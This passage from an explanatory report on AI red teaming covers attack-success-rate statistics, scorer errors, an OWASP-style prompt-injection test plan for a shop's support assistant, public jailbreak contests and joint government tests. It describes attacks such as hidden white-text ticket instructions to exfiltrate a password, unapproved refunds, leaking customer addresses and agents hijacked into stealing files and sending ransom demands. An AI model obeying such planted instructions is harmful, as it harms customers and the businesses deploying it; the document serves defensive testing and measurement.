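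The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%, which matches 573 findings from 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks were full jailbreaks, and 20 more produced partial compliance. The other 253, more than a third, ended in refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore have come from refusals, and exactly 152 findings have a "low" severity rating. The 85% probably includes refusals that the judge scored between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the attacks, or 62.5% with partial compliance included, which is still a high rate for harmful requests.

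The rates for individual strategies don't fit the 85% total either. They are 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP, so no average of them could be as low as 85%. They may be shares of goals for which at least one attack worked, but the paper doesn't define them that way.

Transforms made less difference than their number might suggest. Attacks with no transform had a reported success rate of 80%, compared with 75% for Base64, a standard encoding. The two transforms that gave the model a role or a supposed reason to ignore its rules reached 100%. These figures may include refusals, but they suggest that testers should try the plain attack before spending money on variations.

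The shop can't learn much about its assistant from these results. Llama Scout had no customer records to leak or refunds to issue in this test. Dreadnode's catalogue includes attacks on tools and on communication between agents, but the case study used none of them. The platform labelled findings as prompt injection under OWASP's list, but it assigns these labels automatically from the type of goal and attack, so the label doesn't mean that an attack overcame an operator's instructions.

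Dheekonda and colleagues say the study validates their claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. But they didn't time a human team on the same goals, and they expect a full assessment to take days. The study shows the agent can run a large set of jailbreak tests quickly, but not how much time it would save an experienced tester. Dheekonda and colleagues also make the agent, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

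### A prompt injection test on the shop's assistant

OWASP's AI Exchange has a nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. For the shop, the tester starts with known attacks from a tool or public repository and checks that they cover the main techniques, such as overriding instructions and disguising text. The tester then removes attacks that the shop wouldn't mind, such as getting the assistant to write a poem, but saves them in case the shop changes its mind, perhaps because of the cost.

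The tester needs to tailor the remaining attacks to the assistant's tools and data. The tester pairs each attack with a detection, an automatic check for the specific harm. The tester should also add an ordinary request that resembles the attack to each pair, to check whether the defences also block real customers.

| Aim of the attack | Route | Detection | Ordinary request that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
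| Get a refund above £50 without staff approval | Chat | A payment record with no approval | A £30 refund for a damaged item |
| Obtain another customer's address | Chat | A planted address in the reply or a tool call | A customer asks for his own address |
| E-mail a customer's order details to an attacker | Hidden text in a ticket | A call to the e-mail tool with an address that isn't on the account | A customer asks for a copy of his order by e-mail |
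| Give customers a false returns address | An edited help page | The planted address in a reply | A customer asks where to return a parcel |

A detection has to be specific enough for the application. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker asks for someone's phone number, and the detection treats any series of digits as a leak. At the shop, that detection would raise a false alarm whenever the assistant mentioned an order number. Searching for a planted phone number instead would avoid these false alarms.

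In another OWASP example, a support desk much like the shop's receives a ticket with an instruction written in white text on a white background. The instruction is to retrieve a database password and include it in the answer. The detection checks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside.

The tester sends direct attacks through the assistant's normal interface so that the test includes the shop's guardrails. The tester puts hidden instructions in the ticket form or a help page, as a real attacker would. If the tester can't automate this with the existing system, OWASP suggests building a test interface that sends the text through the same filters and processing.

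Next, the tester adds transforms, which disguise the attacks. If only a heavily disguised attack succeeds, the shop can worry less about customers who are just playing around. OWASP does not treat the need for heavy disguise as reassuring when the harm is severe, because attackers have the same tools and may be willing to make the effort.

The suite then runs each attack many times. An attack that works one time in twenty has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, garak's default. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. The tester should also restore the test accounts between runs, or the assistant might refuse a second refund only because it has already paid the first. When testing for poisoned memory, however, the tester has to leave the assistant's memory in place between sessions.

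The suite runs the ordinary requests in the same way. A guardrail that blocked every message containing the word "refund" would do very well against the refund attacks but make the assistant useless for ordinary refund requests. OWASP therefore wants testers to measure false alarms as well as successful attacks.

When an attack succeeds, the shop has to decide whether it can accept the risk. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the set. Anyone can open a ticket, so the shop should treat hidden instructions in tickets as likely. Hidden instructions in help pages are less likely, since an attacker would first need edit access. An alert may reduce the risk if staff can respond in time. They might be able to stop a refund before the money leaves the shop's account, but they couldn't recall an e-mail containing a customer's address.

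The tester saves the whole set for the next deployment and updates it as new attacks appear.

### What automation covers poorly

An agent's actions are harder to test automatically than a model's replies. Cloud Security Alliance points out that PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's state or permissions, or execute its tools. A tester can use PyRIT to tell an assistant that a customer has become a manager and then ask for a £500 refund. If the assistant replies that it has issued the refund, the test shows that the model accepted the false role, but not that the payment code did. To find that out, the tester needs to connect the suite to the payment records or check them separately.

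Attacks that unfold slowly are also hard to test because the simple loop resets the target and scores each attempt straight away. In the kettle attack, the attacker's ticket does nothing until another customer asks a similar question a week later. A suite can reproduce this only if someone writes a test that creates two accounts, leaves the ticket in place and monitors the second customer's session. The Cloud Security Alliance identifies long-term changes in an agent's behaviour as another gap in PyRIT.

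Some faults, such as a broken permission setting or an unsafe document reader in a retrieval system, never appear in the model's replies. OWASP warns that testing with prompts alone won't catch them.

Human approval is also awkward to test automatically, because only a test with real staff can show whether they notice a suspicious refund.

Automated suites are also limited to the techniques in their catalogues and the variations the attacking model can generate. OWASP warns that tools for testing evasion often rely on published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new ones. Dheekonda and colleagues say that no fixed catalogue can be complete, even one with 45 strategies.

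## How far can a suite's score be trusted?

Comparing a suite's scores can be misleading even when the suite works as designed. Suppose a suite reports that 6% of its attacks on the shop's assistant succeeded, down from 9% last month, and the figure for a rival's assistant is 2%. The owner might conclude that the shop's assistant is improving but still behind the rival's, and either conclusion could be wrong.

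### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful, but many studies use the same name for the share of goals reached at least once. If a suite attempts each of 100 goals ten times, and reaches 50 of them exactly once and the rest never, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published definitions are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

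Under either definition, the rate depends on the inputs, the number of attempts allowed, the scorer and the configuration of the target.

A suite's score can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks assembled from 67 techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks qualified, or about 6%. One experienced tester then assembled another 500 from the same techniques, and 385 of those, or 77%, qualified on the same model with the same scorer.

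Some inputs don't test what they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found that one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering a harmless prompt isn't a failure, but it still raises the model's attack success rate.

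The configuration includes the operator's instructions, the guardrails and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in K tries is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^K
```

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.99 to the power of 100), and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

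The formula also limits what a clean result can prove. If a tester runs an attack 300 times without success, the highest rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

If no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. So 300 runs without a success still allow a rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

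These calculations assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real tests often violate both assumptions. If the suite replays a cached reply, or the temperature is so low that the model nearly always gives the same answer, 300 runs may provide little more information than one. A human attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

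The shop also can't tell from an average success rate whether many attacks work occasionally or a few work often. Ten attacks with an average success rate of 1% might each work 1% of the time, in which case about six of them will have worked at least once after 100 tries each. But if one works 10% of the time and the others never do, only that one will have worked.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a January 2025 evaluation of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The testers gave the agent five malicious tasks through indirect prompt injection. These ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

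The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had independently succeeded 57% of the time, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100%. It reached only 80% because some attacks were much harder than others, and repeating the hardest ones did little. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. Averaging results across tasks would not help anyone decide what to fix. For example, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both easy and dangerous, whereas stealing the files rarely worked but would have done a great deal of damage.

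Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the temperature. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 replies per prompt at each of 49 temperature settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with the temperature. More randomness made some prompts less likely to work, but it also gave a small chance to many prompts that had previously had almost none, and that was often enough to produce a success in 49 tries. A team that tests each attack once could therefore raise the temperature and see no change in its score, even though it had made the model easier to break for an attacker who keeps trying.

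### Errors by the scorer

A scorer can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If t is the true success rate, c is the share of real successes that the scorer catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then:

```
observed rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)
t = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)
```

If a scorer catches 80% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, a reported success rate of 10% means a true rate of (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. In 1,000 attempts, the scorer would catch 53 of the 67 real successes and wrongly flag 47 of the 933 failures. Nearly half of the 100 reported successes would be false alarms, and 14 real ones would be missing.

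The correction works only if c and f were measured on replies like the ones in the test. If this scorer reported a rate of 3%, the formula would give a negative rate. That could be chance in a small test, but in a large one it would mean the error rates don't apply to this target.

A result with no flagged successes also needs correcting for scorer error. If the scorer produces no false positives but misses a fifth of real successes, 300 runs with nothing flagged are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, compared with 1% if the scorer caught every success.

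### The scanner comparison of 2024

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four free tools: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure code. The researchers, all at Fujitsu, ran about 5,000 attack prompts against four models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They also labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check how large the scorers' errors were.

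All four tools made notable errors. The worst case, in garak, was a 26% margin of error, which Brokman and colleagues equate to misjudging 37% of successful attacks. The results for jailbreaks on GPT-4o show how much the choice of tool mattered:

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate on GPT-4o | Scorer's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
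| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A buyer would conclude that GPT-4o is fairly secure from the Giskard result alone, but fairly insecure from the garak result alone. Scorer error explains only part of the gap, because the tools also sent different attacks.

Some scoring errors were crude. One scorer treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including a reply offering to produce unethical content. Another searched for a phrase followed by a colon and missed the phrase when the colon was absent. Language models used as judges made subtler errors. In one test, the target's reply contained both a refusal and a harmful answer. The judge identified the harmful answer but classed the whole reply as safe because of the refusal.

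Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's scorers the most reliable, but some of the supporting figures look odd. PyRIT's multi-message test had only 20 prompts, so one misjudged conversation should have produced an error of 5%. The paper reports errors of 0.1% and 0.2% for two of the models. These may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case PyRIT's lead would be smaller.

The comparison used garak 0.9 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2, so it is too old to help readers choose a tool now. But later studies have found the same kinds of error in newer scorers.

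### How good are newer scorers?

Most suites now use a language model as the judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take audio input, checked such a judge against human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed only three of the 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so it rated 45% of the replies unsafe, compared with 37% under the human labels. It was apparently reacting to the subject matter, since all 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

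Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models and compared them with the verdicts of four published judges. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

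However, these replies were unusually hard to judge. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so Schwinn and colleagues kept only the replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed thousands of plain refusals that any judge would recognise. By the paper's counts, human labellers considered about 78% of the remaining replies harmless, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.

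Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Mu tested six scorers on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. It breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each one. A version of StrongREJECT came second. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Scorers that asked a model for a single overall verdict did worse.

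One of Mu's sets came from the developers of JADES, who may share the scorer's assumptions about what counts as a successful jailbreak, but JADES also did best on the second set. A bigger problem is that accuracy can make a scorer look better than it is. The second set had 73 successes among 330 replies, so a scorer that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's scorer reached 85.5% accuracy on that set, yet more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

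The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. On Mu's second set, JADES wrongly flagged only 3.9% of failed attempts as successful. If a suite made 1,000 attempts and ten really succeeded, a scorer with that error rate would flag about 39 failures, so even if it caught all ten successes, roughly four out of five reported successes would be false. When real successes are rare, a scorer can be very accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Real successes are usually rare against a well-defended target, and in attacks that keep sampling until something gets flagged. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

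Some scorers instead undercount successes. Timm and colleagues counted a success only if three automated checks all agreed. Against 600 human labels, their scorer wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore score only about 76%, barely above their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where the scorer missed 33% of successes, the same jailbreak would score about 67% and fall short, assuming the misses were spread evenly. Some jailbreaks still passed the threshold, including ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyber, where the scorer missed 11% of successes.

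Human labels aren't perfect either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses an automated judge that works in stages, which its developers calibrated on 859 labelled replies. Nine people labelled 40 of these, and their agreement on whether a reply was a violation was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was only 0.54 on legitimisation and 0.63 on enablement, the two judgements that lead to the verdict. One person then labelled the rest. The reviewers could apparently agree that a reply was a violation without agreeing on why, which makes it difficult to say what the automated judge should learn.

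Nearly all of this research concerns harmful text, which is fortunate for the shop because its own checks, for unapproved payments and planted data, take little judgement. Where the shop needs a model to judge a reply, it could set the model to err towards flagging and have a person read every flagged reply. That removes most false alarms, though the person would also have to sample the unflagged replies to estimate how many successful attacks the model missed.

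### Comparing one score with another

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be compared only if both are estimates of the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. They give the analogy of a medical trial, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. But the new method got 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if any of them was harmful, while the old one got a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may have been better, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

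Repetition can even make a sophisticated attack unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had an 88% success rate. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer of a new attack should at least show that it works better than sending the same request 50 times without a jailbreak.

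Using the same judge for two assistants doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose each assistant gives in to exactly half of all attacks, and the judge classifies 80% of each one's replies correctly. If the judge catches 90% of real successes against the first assistant and counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, it will report a 60% success rate. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second, it will report 46%. The second assistant looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on its replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests jailbreaks over several messages, two newly released judges differed by about 30% on the success rate of the same attacks on the same models.

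The shop is in a better position than most researchers because it can run the same attacks the same number of times before and after an update. It should still label a sample of replies from both versions. If the model explains its refusals at greater length after the update, a judge like the one in *SARSteer* might count more attacks as successful even though the assistant is no less safe.

### Fixed attacks and new ones

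Even if every response is scored correctly, a suite's score covers only the attacks in the set. Scores from a fixed set tend to overstate security because developers can prepare for published attacks, so Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them.

CAISI used AgentDojo to measure how much difference new attacks can make. In this open-source test, an agent does ordinary work in simulated settings, such as a bank or an office, while attackers try to hijack it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well on the test, with the strongest existing attack succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the tasks in the office setting, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker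 might not need to know much about a particular company's system.

The model was the same for both figures. Someone who read only the first would have thought the agent resisted roughly nine attacks in ten. Without the held-back tasks, the 81% might have reflected attacks tailored to a few specific cases.

Defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Newer models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. However, one success among thousands of attempts doesn't mean a model is easy to hijack, and success rates differed sharply between models.

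Fixed tests remain useful for finding targets that fail even easy attacks. In the FAR.AI test, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither random search nor the expert found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the result for those two models is weak evidence of how they would hold up against such attacks.

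### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that when companies or governments treat AI red teaming as the answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They studied six exercises on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed the research literature.

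A study of six red-teaming cases found little agreement on what red teaming was for or how to do it. Companies often gave testers a goal as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour, hoping for a wide range of results, but testers with limited time went back to whatever produced harmful output most easily, so harder areas may have gone untested. The organisers published examples of what they had found in only three of the cases. They had no standard for what to disclose, so an outsider could learn that red teaming had taken place but not what it had covered.

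Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming well in private. Their evidence is what companies chose to publish by early 2024, which may leave out a lot of good work. But that limitation doesn't help the companies much, because the researchers' complaint is that the public can't tell good work from bad.

They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after every test. The table shows some of these, with answers the shop might write.

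| Stage | Question | A possible answer for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What is the target, in which version and with which guardrails? | The whole assistant, with the model version and guardrail settings that customers get |
| Before | What is the threat, and how much risk is acceptable? | A customer who wants unearned refunds or other people's data; some small refund losses, but no data leaks |
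| Before | What counts as success, and can someone else repeat the test? | An unapproved payment or a planted record in the wrong account; the shop keeps all attacks and settings |
| During | Who are the testers, and what might they overlook? | Two security testers and one AI specialist, none of whom speaks Chinese |
| During | What time, access and tools do they have, and would a real attacker have the same? | One week, two customer accounts and PyRIT; an attacker could take longer |
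| After | Who sees the findings, and what does the shop withhold? | The shop and the model's provider see everything; the public sees a summary without working attacks |
| After | Who is responsible for repairs, and how will they check them? | A named engineer, who repeats the successful attacks and tries new variations |

The best reply to the charge is that a limited test is worth having if its limits are clear. A successful attack proves there is a flaw, however narrow the test. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism of success rates. If a tester gets a £500 refund even once, the shop has something to fix, whatever the sample size.

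Timm and colleagues apply this reasoning to their whole standard. They say that passing doesn't guarantee security, but failing means that a developer has left out defences others already use. They list the techniques they included, the kinds they excluded and their scorer's error rates, so a reader can work out how little a pass covers. Their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks were a simple random sample of those, and none were universal, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist among the combinations.

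This answers most of the complaint about vagueness but doesn't fully answer the one about reassurance, because people may remember a leaderboard's ranking and forget its exclusions. The shop could create the same problem by putting "passed an AI security test" on its website, even if the test was sound. A more honest summary would give the date and model version, and say that 40 attacks, each sent 300 times through chat and tickets, produced no unapproved refunds. It would also say that nobody tried attacks through the help pages or adapted attacks to the assistant's replies.

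## What does collaboration add?

Nobody attacked through the help pages in the shop's test. A second specialist, entrants in a public contest or another laboratory might have tried that route. Adding any of them would take time and money, and they might only find the same flaws again.

### Different specialists on one team

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, began with conventional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models. Its specialists, whatever their field, now record their findings under the same headings. Bullwinkel and colleagues list these as the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact.

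The video application with an outdated copy of FFmpeg shows why collaboration is useful. A malicious user could upload a specially made video file to exploit a server-side request forgery flaw, possibly gaining access to internal resources with higher privileges. A team of jailbreak specialists could have tested the model for weeks without finding this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources, which should limit the damage if it has another flaw.

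Microsoft's team uses PyRIT to vary prompts, run long attacks and repeat them often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. People decide which risks matter, plan attacks that pass through several components and define harms that nobody has written a test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust a model to recognise hate speech, but not to judge advice on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons. In several operations, neither the team nor its models could assess the replies, so the team had to ask outside specialists.

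Some tests need both repetition and human judgement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts that described people at work without giving their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. In another test, people played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was considering self-harm. The team is writing guidelines for these conversations with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

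Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many of their findings depended on a specialist or on PyRIT. Their cases show what a mixed team can find, but not how much more it finds than a team of similar size with one kind of expertise.

### Obstacles inside organisations

A well-chosen team can still fail if its employer doesn't want to hear the results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm or did closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing that began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch.

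One tester from an outsourcing firm described an attack on a weather-prediction system. His team reached the back end and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought might work as publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Another outsourced tester's boss gave him a similar hint on the fifth day of a test. Hiring an outside firm therefore doesn't guarantee an independent test. The shop's testers should report to somebody who won't be blamed if the assistant launches late.

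Working closely with developers can also make testers less inventive. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where those colleagues have already built defences. In another case, the instructions limited the testing. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. He could find listed terms this way, but not harmful answers that contained none of them.

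The interviewees were much less enthusiastic about automation than Microsoft's team. Eleven of 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which some found inaccurate or unsuited to their work. One tester did use ChatGPT to rewrite a small supply of convincing misinformation in many ways. His team was smaller than the defenders' team, and the extra material helped it take the lead in their exercises.

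More than half the interviewees had under a year's experience, and Ren and colleagues recruited some of them through other participants, so the study can't show how common these obstacles are. But it describes pressures that companies have little reason to mention when publishing their own red-teaming results.

### Contests open to the public

Contestants from outside a company are less exposed to that pressure. In August 2023, leading AI companies provided their language models for a contest at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023), then a White House science official, called it the first public assessment of its kind.

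More than 2,200 people took part in the Generative AI Red Team Challenge over two and a half days. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, about nine per conversation, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a *Jeopardy!*-style competition with eight models. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that contestants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political event, or 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

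Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, argued that public events bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team does (ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*). The contestants included 220 community college students. But the organisers had already chosen the 21 challenges, so the contestants' varied backgrounds probably influenced how they attacked more than which harms they looked for.

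The 2024 contest gave participants more freedom. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner explains that the organisers asked for flaws not covered by the model card, which describes what a model is supposed to do. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has since run larger contests on agents. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the one in March and April 2025, which offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Contestants attacked agents that had simulated tools, either through the chat or by planting instructions in outside data. A later contest covered only indirect injection, had a $40,000 prize fund and appears to be the one CAISI reported on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect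 Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this contest, which also required contestants to hide the attack from the user. If an agent made the harmful tool call but mentioned it in its reply, the attack would normally count as a failure.

| | 2025 contest | Successor, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, with 37 in the main results |
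| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588, without exact duplicates |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of sessions on average | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Judging | Automated, with appeals to human experts | A program checked the agent's actions and a model judged its final reply; most scenarios used both |

The published rates aren't comparable, because the first is per session and the second is per attempt. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4% for the first contest and 3.2% for the second. These figures still can't show whether agents became safer, because the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed.

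In the 2025 contest, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. This makes indirect injections a clear priority for defenders, and it is a reason for the shop to devote more of the next test to tickets and help pages.

Because contestants attacked many models, the organisers could also see which weaknesses the models shared. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model in the contest. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tested only its own product could not have found this pattern. These models are no longer the newest, but the method would help the shop if it were choosing between providers.

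One contestant submitted the most widely effective group of attacks in the later contest, 63 nearly identical messages that presented the task as a simulation with its own false controls. Together, the messages worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A large contest may therefore be valuable partly because it can attract one exceptional attacker, whom a company hiring a team of three would probably miss.

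Successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants hadn't run out of attacks that worked. But they could reuse an effective attack in new scenarios, so the steady rise doesn't mean they kept finding new weaknesses.

The contestants had some advantages over a real attacker, since they could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. But the attack had to work within one turn, so they couldn't keep trying over a long conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as estimates of how often agents are hijacked in practice.

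Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the company behind Beam, is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest on agents in production software. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, although as a sponsor it isn't neutral. Testing production software could fill a gap, because the earlier contests relied on simulations.

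### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have tried sharing a single test between laboratories. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, has published three joint exercises. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents and involved nine institutes and government offices. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity.

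For the fraud and leakage tests, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file. A third group contained a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to publish some tweets when one included a password. Singapore ran two models as agents. People who knew each language labelled the results, and two other models judged them separately.

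The agents behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average with one model and 23% with the other. They seemed slightly safer in English overall, but this was true of only one model. Each model ran only once in each language, and three tasks were enough to change a score by two percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

Translation also changed the test itself. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, the tool might fail. In tasks where the user had overlooked a risk, failing to use a tool counted against the agent, so a translation error could look like unsafe behaviour. A laboratory that worked only in English would not have encountered this problem.

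The two automated judges also disagreed with the human labels at different rates in different languages, from 15% to 36% of cases for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. A shop that checked its automated judge only in English couldn't assume the same error rates for customers who write in Hindi.

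Some disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human labellers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automated judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. Two laboratories could therefore report different results from identical records of an agent's actions.

The exercise showed less about whether another laboratory could reproduce the whole test. In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the main experiment and most of the others labelled its output. France ran a variation with another model and simpler instructions for the judge, which no longer had to identify the type of task. South Korea varied the temperature, ran five trials at each setting and found no significant difference. That fits the finding by Chouldechova and colleagues that temperature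 has little effect on the average success rate for a single reply. Seah and colleagues could use these variations to examine the method, but neither exactly repeated Singapore's test.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the roles of ten institutes in all three exercises. They found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them, though Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the third, including some on phishing and impersonation. Canada is wealthy, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

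Adan and colleagues argue that institutes can help with an evaluation without gaining the ability to conduct one. The automated scorers did worst on some of the languages whose speakers had the least control over how the scorers worked. The team recommends that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. Direct access also has a practical benefit, because a tester who has to send attacks to another laboratory and wait for the results can't easily follow up a strange reply.

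### What shared testing requires

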